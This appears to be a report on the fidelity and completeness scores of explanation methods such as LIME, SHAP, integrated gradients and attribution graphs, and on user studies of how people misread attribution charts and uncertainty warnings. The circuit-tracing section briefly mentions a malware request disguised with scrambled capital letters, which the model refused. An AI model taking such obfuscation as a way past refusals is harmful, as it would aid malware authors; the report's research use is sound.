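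A fidelity score is meant to expose this problem. To calculate R², a common one, divide LIME's weighted sum of squared differences by the variation of the outputs around their average, then subtract the result from 1. A perfect fit scores 1, and a line that does no better than the average scores 0, as the flat line does here.

Suppose the software makes three equally weighted copies of the case x = 1, at −1, 1 and 3. The best-fitting line has a slope of 2.

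| x | Model's output | Line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −0.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.67 | −2.67 |
| 3 | 9 | 7.67 | 1.33 |

The squared differences add up to 10.67 and the variation around the average is 42.67, so the fidelity score is 0.75. If the copies are at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 instead, the slope is still 2, but the score rises to 0.999. Both charts show the same coefficient for the same model and case. Slack and colleagues criticise fidelity scores because the scores depend heavily on details such as how the software alters the copies, and so may not reflect the quality of the explanation.

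The score of 0.75 means that the line accounts for three quarters of the variation in the model's outputs over these copies, not that the explanation has a 75 per cent chance of being right or that the model is 75 per cent accurate. A high score may also come from artificial copies that resemble no real pump. A low score can be harmless, because when the outputs hardly vary over the copies, R² can be near 0 even if the line is close to all of them.

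Slack and colleagues suggest a different measure of fit, which they write as P(ε = 0). It is a probability density and can exceed 1, though readers could mistake the notation for the probability that the explanation is exactly right. With many copies and a typical weighted error of 0.1, the density is about 4.

Fidelity scores are still useful when an explanation looks wrong. *Uncertainty in XAI* quotes an argument that an unreasonable explanation may mean either that the system is faulty or that the explanation describes a sound system poorly. A low fidelity score makes a poor description more likely, while a high score on realistic copies gives the reader more reason to examine the model.

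### Bars that do not add up

Integrated gradients is an attribution method for neural networks and other models with a computable gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with each input. It moves in a straight line from a reference input, such as an all-black image, to the real one, and averages the gradient along the way. The attribution value of a feature is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line

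where xᵢ is the feature's real value and x′ᵢ its reference value. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* explains the appeal of such methods by their completeness: the attribution values sum to the change in output between the reference and the input. Software approximates the average with a limited number of steps, however, so the sum can fall short or overshoot. The completeness gap is the difference between the actual change and the sum of the bars.

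For the model x², with a reference of 0 and an input of 3, the output changes by 9. The gradient is 2x, so three steps starting at 0, 1 and 2 give gradients of 0, 2 and 4. Their average is 2, so the bar is 3 × 2 = 6 and the gap is 3. With 30 steps, the bar is 8.7 and the gap is 0.3. A large gap is therefore a good reason to increase the number of steps.

A gap of zero is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. Suppose the model also receives a second input and ignores it. Bars of 9 and 0 would be right, but bars of 4.5 and 4.5 also add up to 9. *Soft Local Completeness* (Haddad, Barkan and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that completeness over the whole input does not ensure a faithful explanation. It calls for attributions to be approximately complete within sub-regions as well, and introduces a "completeness gap" for that purpose, so the term does not always refer to the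 numerical shortfall described here. The total is even less informative for SHAP, because its bars add up by design.

A completeness gap also can't show whether the reference was a sensible choice. If the reference in the example were 1 instead of 0, the exact bar would be 8 and the gap would still be zero.

### Error nodes in language models

Researchers who study language models use related warnings. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains a model's next word with an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps between the prompt and the output. This work uses "feature" differently, to mean a pattern of activity inside the model, such as one that responds to the word "digital". This section calls such a pattern an internal feature.

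To find internal features, the researchers train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of certain blocks inside the model, then replace those blocks with it. When they did this to an 18-layer research model using the largest transcoder, the modified model's most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) matched the original's on about half of the test prompts.

The replacement model built from transcoders matches the original too poorly to explain individual outputs, so for each prompt researchers add back whatever the transcoders missed. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) defines an error node as the difference between a block's true output and the transcoder's reconstruction of it. With these differences added back, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original for that prompt. Because the error nodes guarantee this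 match, it does not show that the graph is right.

An error node has arrows leading out but none leading in, and nobody can interpret it. It marks where the explanation fails, not where the model made a mistake. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refused a disguised request for malware, written with scrambled capital letters. Almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what led to the refusal.

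Two scores summarise how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Both use the absolute values of the influences entering each node, rescaled to add up to 1. For example, the output node might receive 0.8 of its influence from internal feature A and 0.2 from an error node, while A receives 0.7 from a word in the prompt and 0.3 from another error node.

- The replacement score is the share of influence that runs all the way from the prompt to the output without starting at an error node. Here it is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.
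- The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, weighted by the node's influence on the output. Here the shares are 0.8 and 0.7, the weights are 1 and 0.8, and the score is about 0.76.

The replacement score falls quickly as paths get longer, because every step can lose some influence to error nodes. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues compared their transcoder with an older design that treats each layer separately. The completeness scores were close, at 0.80 and 0.78, but the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. A reader who saw only the completeness scores would miss most of the difference. The completeness score is unrelated to the completeness of integrated gradients.

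The scores also depend on how much detail the graph shows. A full graph is too large to read, so the software removes the less influential nodes and counts them as errors. For one prompt, using the same model and transcoder, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, and a graph with 27 nodes scored 0.58. A low score may therefore mean only that someone chose to show fewer nodes.

Some omissions do not lower the scores. The method takes as given the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words. When the researchers gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to an internal feature that is active on tokens following "(b)", but it did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. Misnamed features do not lower the scores either, and Ameisen and colleagues report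 making many labelling mistakes, even for simple addition.

High scores also don't establish that the transcoder works in the same way as the model. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a transcoder with no reconstruction error on its training data might have learned a fundamentally different function. They therefore tested the graphs by intervening on the original model. Over 20 prompts, the influence between internal features in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching features off. In a broader test, they disturbed both the model and its replacement. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the discrepancies grew over subsequent layers. These tests support using the graphs to form hypotheses. The researchers use the scores to track progress and to flag prompts that their method handles poorly.

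More people now see these numbers. Hanna and colleagues released a free library that works with models of up to 14 billion parameters and connected it to Neuronpedia, a website where users can trace graphs without writing code. They warn that graphs may miss important mechanisms when much of the influence comes from error nodes. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a later tool that retrieves scores from Neuronpedia and includes them in an automatic report on each graph. Ameisen and colleagues validated their graphs against the model's behaviour, but this does not show what a user of such a report would conclude from a score of 0.61.

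### The warnings compared

The conclusions below assume that the software has computed the warning correctly and that any prior is reasonable.

| Warning | What causes it | Correct conclusion | Tempting wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval from BayesLIME or BayesSHAP | Random choice of altered copies | With many more copies, the bar would probably settle in this range | The bar describes the model correctly to within this range |
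| Interval from Marx and colleagues | Limited training data | The best possible model's bar probably lies in this range | The bar is wrong for the model in use |
| Interval from measurement error | Inaccurate input | With an exact measurement, the bar would probably lie in this range | More copies or more training data would narrow it |
| Fidelity score (R²) of 0.75 | A linear explanation of a non-linear model | The explanation reproduces 75% of the variation in outputs over the altered copies | The explanation, or the prediction, has a 75% chance of being right |
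| Completeness gap in integrated gradients | Too few steps between reference and input | The bars miss the change in output by this amount | A gap of zero means that the bars credit the right features |
| Error node | Imperfect reconstruction by the transcoder | The graph cannot trace this influence any further back | The model made a mistake here |
| Completeness or replacement score | Error nodes, plus any nodes removed for display | This share of the influence in the graph does not come from error nodes | The graph correctly explains this share of the model's computation |
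| Shapley residual | Interaction or, with conditional SHAP, correlation | What the feature adds depends on which other features are known | The true bar lies within this distance of the printed one |

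## How people read attribution values that carry no warning

Someone who draws a wrong conclusion from a chart with a warning might have drawn it from the same chart without one. Suppose 60 per cent of readers who see an interval around the +60,000 euro bar for floor area conclude that extending the house would raise the estimate. The interval contributed to that mistake only if fewer people reach the same conclusion from the plain bar. Several studies of plain charts have found fairly consistently that most people can find the longest bar, but far fewer notice when a chart doesn't contain the answer to a question.

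### Finding the right bar

In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on Boston house prices from the 1970s. The data had 12 features, such as the crime rate and the number of rooms. They used SHAP to explain the model's estimates for two houses. The 267 participants in their first experiment came from Prolific and had at least a bachelor's degree. Each saw two of three kinds of chart, one for each house.

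- A bar chart draws every attribution value from the same zero line.
- A waterfall chart starts at the model's average estimate and begins each bar where the previous one ended, so that the last bar finishes at the prediction.
- A force plot lays the bars end to end in a horizontal strip, with the positive and negative contributions pushing towards the prediction from opposite sides.

The researchers expected the waterfall chart and the force plot to work better, because both show that the values add up to the prediction. They asked nine questions about each chart. The right-hand column below shows whether each answer is visible on the chart or requires a further assumption about the model.

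| Question | What participants had to work out | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 | Which feature contributes most to the predicted price | Reading |
| Q2 | Which feature is among the three most (or least) important | Reading |
| Q3 | Which features have a positive or negative impact | Reading |
| Q4 | Which feature is, for example, the second most important negative contributor | Reading |
| Q5 | Which features would raise the predicted price if the model did not consider them | Inference |
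| Q6 | What happens to the predicted price if a given feature increases | Inference |
| Q7 | What effect two features have together | Reading and addition |
| Q8 | Which is the smallest set of features that would put the price above a given amount if the model considered them | Inference |
| Q9 | Which combination of features would put the price above a given amount | Inference |

Collaris and colleagues grouped the questions differently, into basic understanding (Q1 and Q2), positive or negative impact (Q3 to Q6) and additivity (Q7 to Q9). Their regression coefficients imply roughly the following scores for a typical participant in the first experiment.

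| Questions | Bar chart | Waterfall chart | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic understanding | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Positive or negative impact | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| Additivity | 49% | 56% | 40% |

The middle row looks surprisingly low, since it is easy to see whether a bar points left or right. This is partly because Q3 had two correct answers and participants had to select both. Q6 also lowers the average, because almost everyone got it wrong. Without Q6, the bar chart's score on the other three questions would be between 55 and 60 per cent. That is still well below the score on the basic questions, but a fairer measure of how well people read the direction of a bar.

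Bar and waterfall charts did not differ significantly on the first house participants saw. On the second, the waterfall chart had a slight advantage on the impact and additivity questions. Force plots did worse at first, particularly on the basic and additivity questions, but the gap disappeared among people who had already worked through one of the other charts. Participants also rated force plots as less informative. Collaris and colleagues point out that only the force plot had a horizontal layout, which may explain some of the difference.

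A second experiment, with 279 new participants, tested whether better design would help. The researchers made the waterfall chart run from top to bottom and moved the positive contributions in the force plot to the right. Neither change led to a notable improvement. The researchers recommend avoiding force plots and tentatively suggest plain bar charts. The waterfall chart's connecting lines show directly that the values add up, yet they gave people little help with questions about adding values. A mark added to warn of uncertainty may help readers just as little.

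The explanation method and its presentation can also have separate effects. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (Rago et al., 2024) studied explanations for a tool that assesses cancer risk. It compared charts with text, and SHAP with Occlusion-1, which removes one feature at a time and records how the prediction changes. The format, rather than the method, was often the critical factor.

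The two methods are still not interchangeable. If Occlusion-1 treated a removed feature as SHAP treats an unknown one, it would give the invented house 80,000 for floor area, 60,000 for the district and −10,000 for age. These values add up to 130,000, but the estimate is only 90,000 above the average. The sum is too high because Occlusion-1 counts the interaction between area and district twice. A reader who found the text version easier would still need to know which method produced the numbers.

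### Questions that the chart cannot answer

Q6 tests for an interventional reading. Participants could answer that the price would increase, decrease or stay the same, or that they could not tell. The last answer was correct because a Shapley value is not a forecast. However, 91 per cent of participants said the price would increase or decrease, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

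Collaris and colleagues suspect that participants relied on common sense, such as the assumption that more crime must lower the price of a house. This would be a different mistake from treating the bar as a forecast. A house in a quiet district may have a positive bar for crime because its low crime rate raises the estimate. Someone who treats that bar as a forecast would say that more crime raises the price, while someone who relies on common sense would say the opposite. The 91 per cent includes both kinds of answer.

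*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, which used the same Boston data, found the same habit in an initial trial. Participants projected their own ideas about labels such as "crime rate" onto the explanation instead of interpreting what LIME or SHAP showed. The researchers therefore renamed the features F1 to F5 for the main study. This made the questions a purer test of chart reading but a less realistic one, since practitioners almost always know what their features mean.

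*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested more systematically whether people notice that information is missing. The researchers recruited 200 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific, 79 per cent of whom reported no or negligible knowledge of machine-learning algorithms. Participants saw explanations of a model that used biomarkers such as glucose and body mass index (BMI) to predict whether someone had a high risk of a chronic disease. Of these participants, 101 saw explanations of a logistic regression, which gives each feature a fixed weight, and 99 saw explanations of a decision tree. Both models are simple enough to explain exactly, so a poor approximation could not have caused the participants' mistakes.

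Everyone saw four types of explanation, each for a different disease and a different person:

- a feature importance chart, with a bar for how much the model relies on each biomarker overall
- a decision surface, which maps how one person's result changes as two biomarkers vary
- a counterfactual, a sentence describing the smallest change that would alter the result
- the model architecture, meaning the equation or the tree itself.

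After each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. One was about something the explanation showed. For feature importance, an example was that the model used all seven biomarkers and that glucose mattered most. The other was about something it left out, such as whether a higher BMI and insulin level would increase the predicted risk. The importance chart had no negative bars, so it could not show the direction of an effect, and the right answer was "cannot infer".

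The table lists the explanations from easiest to hardest, as participants rated them. Figures marked "about" follow from the paper's regression coefficients.

| Explanation | Correct about a fact it shows | Recognised that information was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Model architecture | 50% | about 27% |

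Random guessing among the three possible answers would be right a third of the time. For feature importance, participants recognised missing information in only about a fifth of cases, so either the chart must have led them to a wrong answer or they must have been reluctant to say that they could not infer one. There is evidence of reluctance, as they chose "cannot infer" for an average of 1.875 of the eight statements, although it was correct for four. The scores imply that they chose it about 28 per cent of the time when it was right and 19 per cent when it was wrong, so they were only slightly better at spotting missing information than the low scores first suggest.

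Prior knowledge probably accounts for some of the errors. Many people have heard that a high BMI increases the risk of diabetes, and they may have marked the statement as true without checking the chart. Prior knowledge is a less convincing explanation for the errors on the decision surface, where the statement was that BMI and glucose were the most influential of all seven factors for this person. The surface showed only those two because the researchers had picked two features to plot, and most participants did not recognise that it therefore could not show whether the statement was true. Xuan and colleagues suggest that people assume a feature shown to affect a prediction must also be the most important one.

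These results apply to attribution values only with some caution, because the importance chart described the model's behaviour over all patients, whereas an attribution value belongs to one prediction and has a sign. A SHAP chart would show whether this patient's BMI had raised or lowered the estimated risk, but not what a higher BMI would do, which is close to what Collaris and colleagues asked in Q6. People also make inferences in the opposite direction. Xuan and colleagues cite work by Chromik and colleagues in which readers used additive explanations of single predictions to infer how the model behaved in general.

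### Easy charts and confident mistakes

Xuan and colleagues conclude that the easier an explanation is to understand, the more likely people are to misinterpret it. Their data support this less firmly than the paper's title suggests. Participants recognised missing information significantly more often with counterfactuals than with any of the other three explanations. The model architecture was the hardest to understand, yet people did only slightly better with it than with the two easiest displays, and the difference was not significant in the regression. The statements also differed between explanations, so some may have been harder to judge. A safer conclusion is that an easy chart does not protect people from misinterpreting it, since those who did well on the facts shown were no better than anyone else at recognising what was missing.

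Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Their confidence averaged 72 for statements about facts that the explanations showed and 67 for statements about missing information. For feature importance, confidence did not differ significantly between the two kinds of statement, even though accuracy fell from 68 per cent to about 20 per cent.

On questions about facts the importance chart showed, people who answered correctly were more confident than those who did not. But on questions about information the chart left out, people who misinterpreted it were more confident than those who recognised its limits. Xuan and colleagues found that the least confident quarter chose "cannot infer" 1.95 times on average, barely more than the 1.875 for everyone, so a general tendency for unsure people to choose that answer explains little of the pattern.

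Ratings of ease or confidence are therefore a poor guide to whether a chart needs a warning. Participants' ease ratings put the four explanations in the same order as their scores on the facts shown, but not their scores on missing information. Collaris and colleagues similarly found that people who found a chart more informative tended to score higher on the quiz. A designer who asks users whether a chart is clear may learn something about how well they read the bars, but very little about whether they will treat a bar as a forecast.

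### What counts as a correct answer

The studies do not all use the same criterion for success. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* defines comprehensibility as the ability to transfer information about feature contributions from explained cases to others of the same class. Its 46 participants had backgrounds in machine learning or data science. The researchers randomly assigned 24 to LIME and 22 to SHAP. They sorted the Boston homes into low, medium and high price classes.

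Participants studied the explanations of three homes that the model had classed as low-price. They then used what they had learned to answer four questions about each of two other low-price homes. In one question, they had to name two features that strongly influenced the classification, and in the others, they had to say how the values of particular features affected the probability of a low price. They earned 2 points for a correct answer, lost 1 for a wrong answer, and scored 0 for "I do not know".

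The task is open to objection because an attribution value applies only to its own case. F1 may raise the probability of a low price for three homes and lower it for a fourth. In Xuan and colleagues' study, "cannot infer" was the right response to missing information, whereas someone who declined to generalise in this task would have earned nothing. Generalising from similar cases is reasonable at work, and the researchers chose test homes that resembled the explained ones. But a high score shows that people made a useful guess about the model, not that they knew what they could conclude from the bars.

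The definition also affects how to interpret one of the main findings, that scores for SHAP were significantly lower for a home near the decision boundary, where the model was less sure of the class. The SHAP group may have understood the bars less well in that case, or they may have read the earlier charts correctly but those charts may have been a worse guide to this home.

In a later task, participants had to predict the model's output for new homes, including its mistakes. The LIME and SHAP groups did about equally well. Their predictions improved when the researchers added explanations of misclassified and counterfactual homes, and participants then did better with LIME than with SHAP. Groups of 22 and 24 are too small to establish that LIME is better in general. The improvement suggests that people need to see where a model changes its answer or goes wrong before they can anticipate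 what it will do, and a single set of bars rarely shows this.

Even in the quiz by Collaris and colleagues, participants may have earned credit for a conclusion that Shapley values do not fully support. Q8 asked for the smallest set of features that would put the price above a certain amount "if considered by the model". The natural method is to start from the average and add bars until the total passes that amount. For the invented house, with a target of 350,000 euros, this method selects floor area alone, because 300,000 plus 60,000 is 360,000. But the model's expected estimate given only the floor area is 340,000, because the other 20,000 in the bar comes from the interaction with the district.

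The Boston model was a set of boosted decision trees, which can contain many interactions of this kind. A participant who understood them might have hesitated over Q8, while someone who just added up the bars would have answered quickly. Most of the wrong answers probably had a simpler cause, because many people seem to have overlooked the word "minimal". Without that requirement, 52 per cent of answers would have been correct. Still, a Shapley residual would warn against exactly the calculation that Q8 invites, so a study that added residuals to these charts would have to change the question.

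### How far expertise helps

Practitioners make these mistakes too. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) pointed out that few people had evaluated whether interpretability tools help data scientists and other practitioners understand models, as intended. They studied the SHAP software and a generalised additive model (GAM), a transparent model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature. A GAM's chart shows what the model actually computes, without the kind of approximation LIME makes.

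*Interpreting Interpretability* began with six pilot interviews that identified common problems data scientists face, according to a summary of the paper by Jude (2020). In a contextual inquiry, the researchers then observed 11 data scientists using interpretability tools to uncover such problems, and they surveyed 197 more. Jude reports that the data scientists tended to trust the tools too much. Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, cites the study as evidence that data scientists misuse explanations from tools like SHAP and rely on them too heavily. Kumar and colleagues also cited the study in 2020.

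Observing 11 people can show what mistakes practitioners make but not how often they make them, and overtrusting a tool is different from misreading its charts. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) measured the tools' effect more directly in a later, preregistered experiment with 119 machine-learning practitioners. With access to interpretability tools, practitioners spent about a fifth as long on the task and were 17 per cent less accurate about the data and the model.

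The researchers attribute this to bounded rationality, the theory that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. A chart that looks complete gives a busy analyst a reason to stop looking. The theory would also help explain why data scientists trusted the tools in the 2020 study. If practitioners use explanations to save effort, they may give little attention to a warning that takes effort to understand.

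Differences between individuals within the lay studies support the same conclusion, though less strongly. In the study by Xuan and colleagues, participants with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics averaged 2.74 out of 4 on the facts shown, compared with 2.46 for the rest, but they were not significantly better at recognising missing information. More education was modestly associated with better scores on both. The sample provides little evidence about specialists, because only seven of the 200 participants reported even moderate knowledge of machine learning.

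Collaris and colleagues combined their two experiments to look for effects of expertise. People who said they knew more about AI found the charts more informative but scored slightly lower on the quiz. This suggests that familiarity can make a chart seem more useful without making the reader more accurate. The effect was small and knowledge was self-reported, so the result doesn't show that training does harm.

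Specialists may have their own reasons for reading the values interventionally. A LIME coefficient approximates how fast the output changes as a feature changes, at least for small changes and where the linear model fits well. Someone used to LIME can therefore use its chart to answer a question like Q6, and might carry the habit over to SHAP bars that look the same. This is conjecture, but Collaris and colleagues cite their own earlier research on data scientists' mental models, which showed that users may expect a feature importance method to show the effect of an action even when it can't.

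Knowledge of the subject could also either help or mislead readers. An experienced valuer may notice that a bar makes no sense for a particular street. But the valuer has strong beliefs about how crime and floor area affect prices, and may read them into the chart as the participants in the Boston trial did. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to give people with and without that experience the same questions, including some where the chart contradicts common belief.

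Experts may also use the tools for different reasons than novices. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed 23 expert and novice data scientists, and describe the novices as driven by curiosity and the experts by efficiency and caution. Caution might lead an expert to study a warning that a novice would ignore, but an expert in a hurry might skip it. A small interview study cannot show which happens more often.

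## What happened when explanations carried a warning

People often misread plain charts, so a warning could prevent many errors, but it can also cause new ones. Few researchers have tested which effect is larger. *Uncertainty in XAI* noted the shortage of such research, and two years later *Understanding Uncertainties in Explainable AI* (Förster, Hagn and colleagues, 2026) still found "little empirical evidence" about how uncertainty, communicated or not, affects people's trust, reliance and decisions.

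Förster and colleagues searched two digital libraries and twelve journals and conferences and found 923 papers. They kept 52 after screening titles, abstracts and full texts, then added 40 by following references and citations, for a total of 92. Most of these dealt with a single source of uncertainty: the data, the model, the explanation method or the person making the decision. None of the twelve outlets is a medical or psychology journal, so the search may have missed some studies with clinicians. Förster and colleagues cite Walter (2024) as early work on how different sources of uncertainty affect trust and reliance, and note that most earlier studies looked only at short-term effects.

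None of the studies described below was designed to measure whether people drew the right conclusions from a warning. Anyone using the existing studies has to check what each one measured and who took part.

### Studies of explanation quality and trust

Slack and colleagues, who developed the intervals of BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, also ran a study with 31 people to evaluate the quality of the explanations. They report that the explanations accurately captured the importance of the most influential features. This result is about the bars and doesn't show how people read the intervals. A reader of the industrial pump's chart can agree that bearing temperature matters most and still mistakenly believe that the interval covers errors in the thermometer. To test for such misreadings, researchers would have to ask people what an interval implies, ideally by showing them the same bar with a wide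 interval and a narrow one.

*Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* measured trust and satisfaction among 196 German speakers. Participants imagined running a company that wanted to buy a system for recognising handwritten digits. Of these, 96 saw only accuracy percentages. The other 100 also saw the output of Unsupervised DeepView, a tool that draws a whole data set as a map of points and shows sample images labelled "certain" or "uncertain". An image counts as uncertain if the model is unsure of its answer or if someone could easily manipulate the image to fool the model. The display contained no attribution values.

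The second group compared two models with the same accuracy and trusted the one with fewer uncertain points more. On a six-point scale where lower numbers mean more trust, that model averaged 2.9 and the other 3.5. The researchers took this as a sign that the tool helps people calibrate their trust. But a model can also have few uncertain points because it is overconfident. Participants could check for this by judging whether the images labelled uncertain looked hard to read. Of the 85 who explained their decision, 29 said they relied on the images and their labels, and 36 on the number of points. Those 36 could have reached the expected answer without understanding what made a point uncertain.

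The two groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction or trust. The paper calls a difference in mistrust significant, but the p-value was 0.070, above the usual threshold of 0.05, which the researchers had also used to plan the size of the study.

### Ranges on the bars

*Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021) tested attribution intervals more directly. Participants acted as winery quality inspectors. A rating system used five chemical properties to estimate each wine's quality from 0 to 100. Participants gave their own estimate with a ± range, and accepted the wine if they thought its score was above 50. The readings for alcohol and vinegar taint were inexact, and the software carried this measurement error through to the attribution values, which the display called "subscores". Each interval was meant to have a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value.

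The researchers compared five versions of the display. All of them gave the chemical readings and the system's score with their ± ranges.

- The first version had no explanation.
- The second added a bar for each property.
- The third also printed a ± number beside each uncertain bar.
- The fourth suppressed the uncertain bars, which means that the software shrank them and moved some of their value to other properties.
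- The fifth combined suppressed bars with ± numbers for the uncertainty that remained.

In one example, an error of ±1.0 in the alcohol percentage led the software to cut the alcohol bar from +2.5 to +1.3 and the vinegar taint bar from −1.2 to −0.5. It also adjusted the other three bars, so the sum of all five went from 2.3 to 2.6. A suppressed explanation is meant to match the model's output for the exact reading, rather than for the inexact reading as an ordinary explanation is. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that suppressed bars could lead people to think a feature hardly affects the model. Participants could see the original bars by moving the pointer over the display.

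### What twelve people made of the ranges

Before the main experiment, the researchers interviewed eleven students and one former student, from subjects such as medicine, accountancy and computer science. Each rated one or two wines while thinking aloud, using three of the four versions with bars. Most understood that the system added up the subscores to get its score, and several said the ranges helped them. One had assumed that the ±1.9 on the total score was "a random estimation of uncertainty" until she saw the ranges on the individual bars.

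Others drew conclusions that the display did not support. One participant noticed that the subscores had ranges too, and so widened the range on the final estimate. But the subscore ranges only broke down the total score's ±1.9 by property, so this participant had counted the same uncertainty twice. Another was puzzled that the subscore ranges did not add up to the range on the total. The interviewer had to explain that the squares of the ranges add up, because independent errors partly cancel. For example, ranges of ±1.5 and ±1.2 combine to about ±1.9 rather than ±2.7.

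Some participants used only one end of a range. Two who wanted to be safe focused on the worst value alcohol could have and subtracted its range from their earlier estimate. Another added a range to the displayed score because the wine "has a chance to be above 50". A symmetrical range gives no reason to move an estimate in either direction. An inspector might reasonably reject a borderline wine if selling a bad one costs more than discarding a good one, but that difference in cost doesn't justify lowering the estimate of the wine's quality.

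One participant used an uncertainty range to reconcile the system's explanation with her own belief. She had read in a background table that low vinegar taint goes with higher quality, but the bar for a wine with little taint was slightly negative, at −0.1 ± 1.0. She reasoned that the true value might be positive and raised her estimate of the wine by 1. She put the subscore at 1.1, although the range ended at 0.9. She used the range to justify the value she preferred, when it should have made her less sure of any particular value.

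Suppression caused its own misunderstandings. The same participant thought it would "eliminate the uncertainty" in the measurements and make them more accurate, but suppression leaves the alcohol reading as inexact as before. Another said she no longer had to pay attention to the uncertainty of the readings, since she assumed the system had already accounted for it. A more alert participant noticed that suppression had moved an alcohol bar from −6.1 to −0.1, even though the alcohol reading was still far from that of a good wine.

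Wang and colleagues conclude that participants generally understood the ranges and that showing the ranges improves understanding. They base this on what people said in interviews, which they did not score against an answer key. The interviews show that misreadings happen, but twelve people are too few to show how common they are.

### What the ranges changed

The researchers recruited people for the main experiment through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Of the 270 people who attempted the experiment, 147 passed a quiz about the task and the display and finished the survey, and the analysis includes 131 of them. Each person used two of the five versions and rated 15 wines with each, with a time limit and a bonus for correct decisions. The table compares the four versions with bars. Trust, confidence and helpfulness are ratings, where 1 means "slightly agree"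 and 2 means "agree". "No clear change" means the difference from plain bars was not statistically significant.

| Measure | Plain bars | Bars with ranges | Suppressed bars | Suppressed bars with ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per wine | 15.3 s | 18.3 s | No clear change | No clear change |
| Correct decisions out of 15 | 12.6 | 12.0 (no clear change) | 13.9 | 13.6 (no clear change) |
| Participant's ± range divided by the system's | 1.21 | No clear change | 0.97 | 1.06 |
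| Trust in the system's score | 1.35 | No clear change | 1.92 | 1.87 |
| Confidence in own decisions | 1.22 | No clear change | 1.74 | No clear change |
| Helpfulness | 1.86 | No clear change | 2.26 | 2.30 |

Adding ranges to ordinary bars made people about a fifth slower and had no other clear effect. It didn't bring their estimates closer to the system's score or to the true one. Participants may have ignored the ranges or understood them perfectly, and their decisions don't show which. Every version already gave a ± range for the total score, and breaking that range down by property adds little information about whether the wine should pass, so someone who read the breakdown correctly would have had little reason to decide differently.

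The choice of wines also limits what we can conclude from participants' decisions. Wang and colleagues told participants that the system could be wrong, but selected only wines for which its score was on the correct side of 50. Anyone who always followed the original score would have made no mistakes, and anyone who overruled it because of a range could only lose points. Suppression may have improved decisions just by making people more willing to agree with the system. If some of the scores had been wrong, that willingness could have led to over-reliance. The researchers left such cases to future work, partly because people need many trials with feedback to learn when a system fails.

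The participants were lay people, screened with an initial quiz. The researchers also tested them on each version of the display and discarded a person's data for that version if they got more than a third of the questions wrong. This is sensible for comparing displays among people who can read them, but it removes the people most likely to misread a warning, and the researchers did not use the answers to measure how many people misread it.

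Averages may also hide opposite reactions. In an exploratory analysis of the version with ordinary bars and ranges, estimates differed from the system's by an average of 2.1 points among people who said they tolerated uncertainty well and 3.6 points among those who reported less tolerance. The same warning seems to have left some people comfortable with the system's score and led others to move away from it, though a short questionnaire is a rough way to sort people by tolerance.

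The paper mainly recommends showing attribution uncertainty once suppression has made it small, because large ranges slow people down and may worry them. This makes sense if the aim is quick decisions and trust in the system. But practitioners most need a warning when the uncertainty is large, and suppression shrinks both the bar and the range that would have alerted them. The researchers advise restraint in suppression and suggest letting users control it.

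### Scores beside a written explanation

A warning is more likely to improve decisions if it tells people something they cannot otherwise know. He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) created such a situation in *Believing without Seeing*, using vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Participants saw a question, the model's answer and its written explanation, but not the image, much like a blind person using the model as an assistant. They then judged whether the answer was correct or said they were unsure.

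In one example, a model has to identify the time of day in a photo. It answers "noon" and mentions a clock on a building and shadows that suggest the sun is at its highest point. The correct answer is "afternoon". The explanation sounds plausible, but it gets the shadows wrong and omits the time on the clock.

He and colleagues developed two scores to expose such faults. For Visual Fidelity, one language model turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions about the image, and a second model answers them from the image. The score is the share of "yes" answers, here 0.50. Unlike a fidelity score such as R², it compares the explanation with the image, not with the model's behaviour. For Contrastiveness, the software masks the answer where it appears in the explanation and estimates how strongly the remaining text supports each possible answer. Here it gives "noon" 0.98 and "afternoon" 0.72,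 with almost nothing for the other two options. Dividing 0.98 by the sum of all four values gives a score of 0.57. The researchers also multiplied the two scores, which gives about 0.28 here.

The main test used 100 questions from A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about images. LLaVA, a small open model, had answered half of them correctly. Each condition had 30 participants from Prolific, all with at least an undergraduate degree, who each judged ten answers. One control group saw no score, and another saw a random number labelled as the AI's confidence that the explanation was correct.

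| Shown with the explanation | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Unsure | Accuracy, leaving out "unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.7% | 14.0% | 8.7% | 59.1% |
| Random score | 50.7% | 18.0% | 14.3% | 59.9% |
| Visual Fidelity, as a number | 58.7% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 62.9% |
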